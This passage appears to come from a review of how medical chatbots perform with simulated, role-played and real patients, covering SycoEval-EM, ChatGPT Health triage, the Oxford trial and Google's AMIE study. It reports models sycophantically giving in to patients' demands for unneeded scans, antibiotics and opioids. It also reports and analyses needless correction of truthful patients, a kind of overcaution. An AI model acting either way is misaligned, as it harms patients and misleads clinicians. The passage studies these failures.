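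Across 19 models and 1,425 conversations, the model playing the doctor gave in about 36% of the time. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick each did so in 88% of conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, with 75 conversations each. Newer or more capable models did not reliably give in less often, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in less often than some models released years later. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the model judges about which doctors had given in.

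The patient's choice of tactic made no measurable difference, with the models agreeing to between 35% and 39% of requests for each of the five. The type of request did make a difference. The models agreed to 44% of requests for scans, 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the requested scan in 52% of conversations. Peng and colleagues suspect that models, like people, give less weight to harms that are remote or uncertain. Addiction is a vivid danger, while the harm from a needless scan is mostly radiation and incidental findings that lead to further tests.

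These rates are far higher than those in the study of false claims, but the results do not conflict, because the patients here pressed for ten exchanges instead of one and the models differed. The gap in rates suggests that tests with a single objection understate what a determined patient can get from a model.

### When someone close to the patient says it is nothing

The pressure may come from a third person whose opinion the patient repeats. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT in January, days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, short cases that the model receives all at once. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark such as "My friend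 said it's nothing serious". The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

The remarks had no significant effect on cases with one correct level. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were reasonable, they raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The reported odds ratio is 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give about 4.5.

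The paper's summary overstates the evidence by attributing the effect to family and friends who played the symptoms down and reporting that most shifts were towards less urgent care. The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of all 40 shifts (52.5%) were towards less urgent care. Thirty of the 32 shifts that followed a remark also stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The test shows that a bystander's opinion can change a borderline recommendation, but it is weak evidence that reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

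ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This headline result pools the versions with and without a misleading remark. The 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma cases. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and torn aortas, the model made no such error. The error rate across both sets was 17%. The model did well on emergencies that looked like textbook cases and badly when the danger lay in how fast the patient might get worse.

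OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it. That limit ended in July, when OpenAI opened the service to US adults.

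Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for part of the first point in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They reran the vignettes on six other models and changed the format. The original prompt demanded a single letter, told the model to use only the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models rated the case as less urgent than it was in 17% of responses with the original prompt, in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and in 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. In every free-text response counted as an error, the model recommended same-day care, which is too slow on the scale used. In an experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in 0 of 25 trials when it had to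 pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not test that product and their patients never answered a question either. In their free-text test, 60% of answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient had to check or report, and the vignette does not test whether patients do that correctly.

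Later tests suggest that some products recommend too little urgency more often than others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used written questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a tool built for physicians, leaned towards caution.

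### Details that should not matter

A single irrelevant detail can change a model's answer. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each NOHARM case by making changes, such as adding a past illness, that specialists had confirmed should not affect the advice. Every model scored lower on the variants, but the clinical search tools' scores fell less than those of the general models. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell by 21% on average when researchers added distracting clinical details and disruptive patient behaviour.

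These details were true or harmless, so the losses come from distraction alone. An invented detail that points to a particular disease should do at least as much damage, as it did in conversations with simulated patients. General instructions don't reliably prevent these failures. Most of the SycoEval-EM doctors broke the correct guideline at least sometimes, even though it was in their instructions. In CPB-Bench, a warning prevented nearly all of GPT-4's failures but also led it to correct patients who had said nothing wrong.

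### Why models go along with the patient

Companies train most chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters compare two answers, a separate program learns to predict which one people will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the program rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Peng and colleagues point to an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model endorsed implausible claims. Sambara and colleagues add that training usually treats a helpful answer as one that answers the question, and that the rater is often the person who asked it. A patient who wants to know how to take out a splinter may well rate an answer lower if it refuses to tell her.

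Training for approval is a plausible explanation for why models give in, but none of these studies changed a model's training to test it. In SycoEval-EM, models trained in broadly this way gave in at rates from 0% to 100%, so such training does not make giving in unavoidable.

A model may also fixate on the first diagnosis the patient names. In another MedRedFlag example, someone who has found a small bump under the arm asks about the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A clinician would say that lymphoma is rare and ask about the bump, but a model may list chemotherapy and radiation instead. A language model builds its reply by continuing the text it is given, and when that text names one disease, the most natural continuation is to discuss that disease. Software that records only findings and calculates the diagnosis separately, as MoBayes does, would have nowhere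 to enter the patient's theory.

Ping and colleagues examined the reasoning that two of their models write out before answering. When a model used more than 40% of the sentences in its reply to an objection to re-examine its earlier answer, it adopted the false claim about 77% of the time, compared with less than 2% when it did little re-examination. Self-doubt may lead a model to give in, or a model already moving towards the user's view may write more about its own answer. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how a model reached its conclusion.

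### The harm of disbelieving patients

A developer could eliminate sycophancy by making a model refuse every request and doubt every claim. That model would get a perfect score for not giving in on SycoEval-EM, because every patient in that test asks for something they should not have. It would also do well on both MedRedFlag measures, and Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that MedRedFlag does not count needless corrections. They warn that doubting patients' reports can undermine patients' trust and autonomy, and that the clinicians who supplied the reference answers may sometimes have been wrong.

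Needless correction could easily be the more common error. Suppose 3% of questions rest on a false premise, as on the Reddit forum, and a warning in the prompt causes needless corrections in 13% of the rest, as it did with GPT-4. Among 1,000 patients, the model would have 30 to correct and would wrongly correct about 126 others. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different sources. Still, false premises would have to be much more common for a model given such a warning to correct more people rightly than wrongly.

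Current models have shown little sign so far of being dismissive. Physicians reviewed 95 SycoEval-EM conversations, and neither they nor the model judges classed more than 1.1% as curt or unexplained refusals. The physicians did find that the doctor model had dodged the request in 5% to 11% of the conversations, and the panel of model judges caught none of these cases.

In a more worrying example, ChatGPT Health gave normal test results more weight than the patient's own words. A 27-year-old man reported suicidal thoughts in two versions of the same vignette. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his account, but in none when it also included normal blood tests, which cannot rule out a risk of suicide. A checking system that treats every normal result as a reason to doubt the patient would repeat this mistake. More generally, adding measurements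 improved accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing needless appointments, but did not reduce missed emergencies.

A sceptical model could do the most harm to women and Black patients, whose pain clinicians have often underrated. The evidence on whether models treat them differently is unsettled. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the gap could be chance, since their data fit anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. In the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, it underrated the urgency in 4 of 8 responses for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients, but this is one small comparison among many. Earlier work that they cite found effects of race and sex in general-purpose models. Yun and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes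 of tone, grammar and demographic detail shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average, so people who write less fluently may also get different advice for the same illness.

A model that disbelieved patients would also get worse accounts from them. The most common reason people gave for keeping things from clinicians was fear of being judged or lectured, and some of them may tell a machine more because they don't expect that from it.

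### What written tests cannot show

A written test fixes the information the model receives. The triage vignettes list exact durations, numbers of inhaler puffs and, in half the cases, laboratory values, which few people at home could supply. Real patients would leave some of this out, making the task harder, but could also answer questions, making it easier. Researchers cannot tell from vignettes which effect is larger, and they need trials with people to learn whether a patient acts on the warning or on the instructions that follow it.

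The right answer may also be disputable. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 of the most contested triage answers, the physician's choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six.

Every patient in MedRedFlag and SycoEval-EM is difficult, as in MedDialBench, so the scores do not predict how models would perform in a clinic. None of these tests put human doctors under the same pressure from the same patients, so nobody knows how many patients would have got the scan or antibiotic from a doctor.

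## Trials in which people play the patient

Several research groups have run trials in which volunteers play a patient from a written case and describe the symptoms to a model in their own words. These trials measure how well people pass on what they know and how well they use the model's answer, but the volunteers do not have the illness they describe.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the best-known trial of this kind, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote its ten scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Others involved chest pain during pregnancy and bloody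 diarrhoea (heise, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*).

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source, and most of its members used a search engine. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. They chose the action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, as EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* describes. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without participants.

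| | Model given the scenario directly | Person using a model | Person using other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | over 40% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | about 44% | no worse than with a model |

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using chatbots named a relevant condition less often than the control group, a statistically significant difference. They were also no better at choosing what to do. Search engines are a low standard for comparison. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 US adults to judge written cases before and after searching the internet. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses but not their triage.

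The fall of about 60 points in diagnosis received most of the attention. The fall in triage was only about 12 points, partly because the models did poorly at triage even when given the whole scenario directly, choosing the wrong action in 44% of cases. The diagnostic gap may also be partly due to the scoring, because a model that lists several conditions has more chances to include a relevant one than a person who writes down only one.

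These figures describe the chatbots of 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Mahdi thinks extra medical knowledge would have made little difference, since the models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required. A newer model could still do better by asking more questions or answering more clearly, which the trial could not test.

### What the transcripts show

Participants had a true and complete description of the case and no reason to hide any of it. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, notes that they still often left out information the chatbot needed for the diagnosis. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once.

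Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could kill someone with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

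To a doctor, the change in wording is large, because the second participant left out that the headache reached full strength suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding. Science News presents the change as subtle and its effect as unexplained. GPT-4o also made a mistake by not asking how quickly the pain came on. A terrible headache with a stiff neck can mean bleeding or meningitis, so a doctor would ask this, and the answer might have supplied the missing fact. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that chatbots fail to ask because training on text teaches them to extend what is there but not to detect what is missing. This is plausible, but the Oxford trial did not test it.

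The models made other mistakes that had little to do with what participants left out. A GP on the research team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots sometimes misinterpreted important details. They also mixed good recommendations with bad ones, and the University of Oxford reports that participants struggled to tell the two apart.

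The GP writes that the chatbots frequently mentioned the relevant diagnosis, but that participants did not always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer. Scoring only the chatbot's messages would have counted those conversations as successes. It is unclear whether more explicit warnings would help. *But it sounded confident* reports that laypeople usually recognised accurate medical advice from a chatbot but missed some errors, particularly when the condition seemed ambiguous or low-risk. Confident or tentative phrasing made little difference, and disclaimers made people only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion.

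It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed to the gap. Mahdi attributes most of it to the way people used the chatbots. In the experiments with simulated patients, withholding facts lowered the models' accuracy by about 10 points, compared with the 60 points lost in Oxford. The comparison is rough because the models and cases were different, but it suggests that missing facts alone do not explain the Oxford result and that a good part of the loss occurred after the model had answered.

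### Later trials

Trials with people are still rare. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of triage studies, includes four studies of language models, none of which had patients enter their own symptoms.

A team in Berlin compared a general chatbot with a symptom checker, an app built to ask about symptoms and recommend where to seek care. The researchers first watched 24 people using such tools, then ran an experiment with 600, according to Bionity's *Dr. KI under the magnifying glass*. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, reports that a high-performing app raised the share of correct triage decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model did not improve it (54.8% to 54.2%). The people they watched let the software gather and analyse information but combined it and made the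 final decision themselves, so advice can improve a great deal without changing what users do. ChatGPT also made people less likely to look after minor complaints at home, so the harm was mostly unnecessary visits, not missed emergencies.

One difference between the app and the chatbot is who leads the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference with people who described their own symptoms instead of playing a part. Through the Fitbit app, Google randomly assigned 13,917 participants to five agents built on its Gemini models. One agent let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions medical students learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

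For people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers checked whether it appeared among the agent's five suggestions. It did in 77.5% of cases for the agents with standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The four interviewing agents were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. In 517 cases, clinicians also read the conversations and listed possible diagnoses. Their lists contained the right diagnosis less often than the agent's, but they could not ask their own questions, so this is a weaker test of a doctor's diagnostic ability than a consultation would be.

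The result supports interviewing the patient, with some reservations. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some had been diagnosed before they opened the app. Those participants may have described their illness in words learned from their doctor, which would make the agent's task easier. The study also scored the agent's list rather than what users concluded from it, and users' conclusions were a large part of the problem in the Oxford study.

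People do not seem to mind a chatbot asking them questions before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions. Participants valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when it put off answering for several turns, and in a blinded comparison they rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings do not measure accuracy, but they weaken the argument that users would abandon a chatbot that interviewed them.

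A larger trial in China may provide more evidence about newer models. The registration that Syfrah (2025) reproduces describes 6,360 adults who read one of 48 short cases, gave a first diagnosis and triage decision, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet. They may be better than those of ordinary use, because the researchers recruited people with a good record in online surveys and planned to exclude anyone in the chatbot group who took under six minutes and anyone who answered "don't know". These exclusions would remove hurried and confused users, for whom a chatbot is most likely to fail.

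Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford design with a 2026 model. The GP on the Oxford team says that studies of triage by newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But the most prominent of these studies, the test of ChatGPT Health, used written cases instead of participants, so it cannot show whether people now use the answers better.

### Trained actors and AMIE

Google used patient actors, like those in medical schools' practical exams, to test AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues asked trained actors to consult both AMIE and primary care doctors by text chat, without telling them which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Breda and colleagues cite the study as a sign that conversational AI can take a history over many turns.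 Text chat favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely see patients that way and could not see their faces and movements or hear their voices.

A good result with actors is compatible with a poor one in the Oxford study. An actor studies the case beforehand and learns which fact answers which question. Examiners train actors to be consistent so that every student meets the same patient, and a consistent account is usually orderly. An Oxford participant read an unfamiliar case and had to guess which details a chatbot would need. Someone without medical training may not realise that "suddenly" is a more useful detail than "terrible". The systems also differed, since Google built AMIE to take histories and the Oxford participants used general models. Tu and colleagues scored AMIE's diagnosis, whereas Bean and colleagues scored the one the participant wrote down.

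Neither actors nor paid volunteers mislead as ill people do, because both start from a true account that somebody else has written. An actor playing the man with chest pain would read that he has heart disease, but the real man believes that his stent cured it. People playing a part also won't be embarrassed about sildenafil, want a sick note or fear what the hospital might find. Role-play can also introduce errors that illness would not. If the chatbot asks something that the case does not cover, the participant has to guess or say they don't know, whereas a patient could press the sore place or remember what he was doing when the pain began. A frightened patient may also read the answer more carefully than a paid volunteer, so results in real use could be better or worse than the Oxford figures.

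Researchers could give human actors false facts to defend, as Luo and colleagues did with simulated patients, but none of the trials described here tried this. Human actors would probably lie more realistically than language models, because students who feigned an injury in an earlier experiment exaggerated less than models told to do the same.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, reversed the roles by using human doctors and simulated patients. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations from home with a voice version of GPT-4o, which played patients from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible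 diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the doctors had no help and could not look anything up.

The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The trial probably overstates the benefit in a real clinic, where doctors can check guidelines or ask a colleague and most cases are easier. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

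The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, adding 44 points in the most difficult quarter and subtracting about 8 in the easiest. However, the researchers defined a case as hard if the unassisted doctors in the same study had done badly on it. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, it would also count as hard, and the assistant would appear to have helped even if it hadn't.

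When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the unassisted consultations, where the software's suggestions were hidden from the doctors, they made the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference may reflect doctors trusting the assistant too much, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

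The 40% is equally important. These doctors never saw the wrong suggestion but often reached it anyway, because they and the software were working from the same conversation. An assistant given only the patient's story is a poor check on it, as is a second doctor who takes the same history. The simulated patients in this trial were told to stick to their cases, but a patient who invented a symptom would have misled both the doctor and the assistant.

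### What people change about the results of tests

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares transcripts of actors in respiratory cases with conversations in which language models played the patient. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well, but they used more varied words and far fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors in the length of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest in how often it repeated words. The comparison covers one set of transcripts, and no clinicians checked whether its automatic measures matched their own judgement. It also takes actors as the standard, although they speak in a more orderly way than the people in Oxford did.

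Tests without people are still useful for finding faults. A chatbot that misses a haemorrhage when a simulated patient volunteers every fact will probably miss it when a person mentions half of them. A good score is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulated patient has usually told the chatbot more than a person would and nobody has had to act on the answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which covers tasks outside medicine, similarly argues that success with a simulator shows only that the software can handle that simulator. It also reports that the models it examined often rated conversations more favourably than people did, so a simulated patient's opinion of whether the advice was clear can't replace a person's.

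Tests with simulated patients probably understate the damage done by misleading input. In *MedDialBench*, invented symptoms did disproportionate harm when the patient also withheld facts, and the Oxford transcripts show that ordinary people leave facts out without meaning to. A real patient's invented symptom would therefore often appear in an account that already has gaps. A trial could measure this by giving some volunteers a case with one false symptom added, then asking each of them where they would go for help.

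## Supervised use with real patients

Real patients have the illness they describe, and some have a reason to hide or exaggerate part of it. After AMIE did well with actors, Google tested it with real patients at a clinic in Boston. A physician watched every conversation, and every patient had an appointment with a doctor within five days. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is the first account of the study, published in March. According to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October. The main results agree, but the two versions differ on how often the watching physicians had to correct or add something.

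### Who took part

The clinic is a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, the researchers invited adults who had booked an urgent care visit (a prompt appointment for a new problem) about a single complaint. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. Participants had to be existing patients of the clinic, have English as their main language, use its online portal and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of limits set by the hospital's ethics board, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on such complaints.

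The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in that period. Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also kept their appointment. The 98 patients analyzed were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to report. Older patients also have more details they could forget to mention, so the study probably tested AMIE on easier histories than is usual at the clinic.

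Fourteen people started a chat but did not finish it. Seven had technical trouble or departed from the study's procedures, and the system failed for five. The other two turned out to be ineligible, and their cases are the study's clearest evidence of misleading input. Each had an appointment for one problem but wanted to discuss another, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The patient may have given a different reason when booking, or the clinic may have recorded the reason wrongly.

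Two in 114 is a minimum, because Brodeur and colleagues mention these mismatches only as grounds for exclusion. Someone who booked for a cough but wanted to ask about a lump would have stayed in the study. In both known cases, the health record was wrong and what the patient said in conversation was correct. Software that treated the booked complaint as the truth would have discounted the patient's frank account.

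### The five phases of the conversation

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose models, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. After 50 chats its replies had become slow, and the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results mix two models. During each chat AMIE kept a working file with a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, the information still missing and a draft plan. Its instructions divided the conversation into five phases:

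1. Intake: AMIE asked for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking: it asked about symptoms and past illness, choosing each question from the diagnoses it was considering and the gaps in its information.
3. Diagnostic validation: it asked questions that would separate the leading diagnoses, then summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it.
4. Assessment: it presented possible diagnoses and next steps as matters to discuss with the doctor.
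5. Wrap-up: it answered questions, and sometimes revised its assessment, until the patient chose to end.

The summary in the third phase is the conversation's main check on the history. It can reveal AMIE's misreadings, such as recording the wrong knee, but not the patient's own mistakes. A man who believes that a stent cured his heart disease would read "no heart disease" in the summary and agree with it. AMIE had no access to health records, so it could not check his answer against them.

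Physicians who later rated the 98 chats judged AMIE's questions about past illness inadequate in two chats, about family history in four and about medicines in one. These ratings assess how well AMIE took the history, but the study's outcomes did not include a comparison of patients' answers with their records, so nobody knows how many answers were false.

### The safety supervisor

While chatting, each patient shared their screen on a video call with one of seven internal medicine physicians from the hospital. This physician, the safety supervisor, kept camera and microphone off and followed the conversation as it happened. The supervisor had to stop the chat if:

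- there was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
- the exchange with AMIE was causing the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, judging by the conversation;
- the patient asked to end it.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors. The researchers tried this with ten patients first, paused to read all the transcripts, then continued without changing the procedure.

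No supervisor stopped a chat, but some stepped in. Brodeur and colleagues describe three such occasions in the March preprint. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE may have got the date wrong because its training data ended in January 2025, before any of the chats took place.

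The *Lancet* version gives higher figures. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one chat in which AMIE made something up and five to which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at as many as six, twice the preprint's number. Six in 98 is about 6%, but with so few patients the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious.

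The supervisors' corrections are more informative about AMIE than the fact that they never stopped a conversation. A supervisor who noticed a missing question or a wrong date had little reason to interrupt, because they could correct it minutes later. Two of the three corrections in the preprint concerned emergencies, where triage mistakes are most harmful. A person using a chatbot at home would have had no one to ask the extra question.

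### What no stops in 100 chats can rule out

If a supervisor would stop a proportion *p* of all such chats, the chance that a single chat passes without a stop is 1 − *p*. If the chats are also independent, the chance that 100 in a row pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| True share of chats that need stopping | Chance of seeing none in 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
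| 5% | 0.6% |

If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would still have no stops more than a third of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate only if it would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 2.95% for the true rate, *p*. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 chats.

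The Boston result is therefore consistent with supervisors having to stop up to about 300 in every 10,000 chats. Researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

The 3% is a limit on stops, and supervisors stop a chat only if they recognise the danger. If they recognise a share *c* of the dangerous chats, the limit on dangerous chats is 3% divided by *c*, or 6% if *c* is one half. When a chat is dangerous because the patient has left something out or got it wrong, *c* may be close to zero, since the supervisor judges the danger from the same typed account that AMIE has. The man who denies his heart disease, describes a burning feeling and gets sensible advice about reflux would produce a chat that looks safe throughout, so the absence of stops sets hardly any limit on how common cases like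 his are.

The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so a chatbot that told everyone to wait for their appointment would have given acceptable advice to nearly all of these patients. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle emergencies in real life has not been studied.

### How often AMIE found the diagnosis

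Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list, counting very close matches as correct.

| Where the final diagnosis stood on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
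| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| Anywhere (up to seven) | 88 of 98 | 90% |

Reports of the *Lancet* version give matching figures for the first two rows. The sample is small, so the 56% could be off by about ten points either way by chance alone.

How useful these figures are depends on who reads the list. A doctor who is about to examine the patient can work with seven possibilities, so the 90% figure is the relevant one. Someone alone at home has to decide which of the seven to act on, and in the Oxford trial people often failed to identify the right condition from a chatbot's answer.

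The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE either. The three physicians who settled it had not seen AMIE's list, but many of the clinic doctors who wrote the notes had read it before the visit. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. Their illnesses may have been easier to diagnose, or some doctors may have adopted a suggestion from AMIE's list that nothing later contradicted. The 1975 study of history-taking had a similar weakness.

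Eight physicians, three for each patient, also compared unlabelled diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinic doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The lack of a significant difference is a good result for AMIE, because the doctors had the health record, the examination and, in many cases, AMIE's transcript.

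Removing the labels only partly hid the source, however. The raters guessed at the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers had also cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one, usually the doctor's, so the raters did not judge the long lists that patients had seen.

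Brodeur and colleagues also tracked how AMIE's working list of diagnoses changed from one turn to the next. The model's uncertainty shrank by a similar amount whether the final list was right or wrong, and its confidence had no association with its accuracy. When the final list was right, the correct diagnosis tended to appear early and the list improved with further questions. When it was wrong, more questions did not help. A supervisor therefore could not have used the model's confidence to pick out the chats that were going wrong. By the arithmetic of probability, a coherent false story should also raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate.

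### What the doctors did with the transcript

Before the visit, the researchers sent the clinic doctor the transcript and a summary. They later interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most participants. These doctors said the visit had moved from gathering data to verifying it, and they compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student. They also said patients came with their thoughts in order, which left more time for advice and decisions.

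The surveys after each visit are less complete. Doctors returned them for 60 of the 98 visits, so it is unknown whether they read the transcript or summary for the other 38. In 16 of the 60 replies, doctors reported having no chance to read either one, and in the remaining 44 they reported reading at least one. Of those 44 replies, 33 rated the preparation as helpful and one rated it as somewhat harmful. In 25, doctors said that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

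Part of the problem was how the transcripts reached doctors. The chat software had no link to the clinic's record system, so staff emailed the transcripts, and some doctors found they had to prepare for the same patient twice. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee but not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan. Linking the software to the record system could fix much of this, but a safeguard that depends on a busy doctor reading a document will still sometimes fail.

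Nobody measured what the doctors verified. Reading a summary back to a patient only asks the same person again. The doctors could also check the record, examine the patient or order a test, and probably did in many visits, but a tidy written history may make them less inclined to. For example, a doctor who reads "no heart disease" may accept it without asking the questions they would need to ask if they had no written history. The supervisors warned that patients or clinicians might rely on AMIE too much, and that doctors might anchor, meaning that they stick to the first diagnosis someone suggests. Some doctors in the Madrid trial may have done this.

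### The Kenyan trial

The Boston study had no comparison group, so it cannot support claims about how much AMIE improves on ordinary care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. A much larger trial in Kenya had a comparison group, but it tested a different use, in which the language model advised the clinician and had no contact with the patient.

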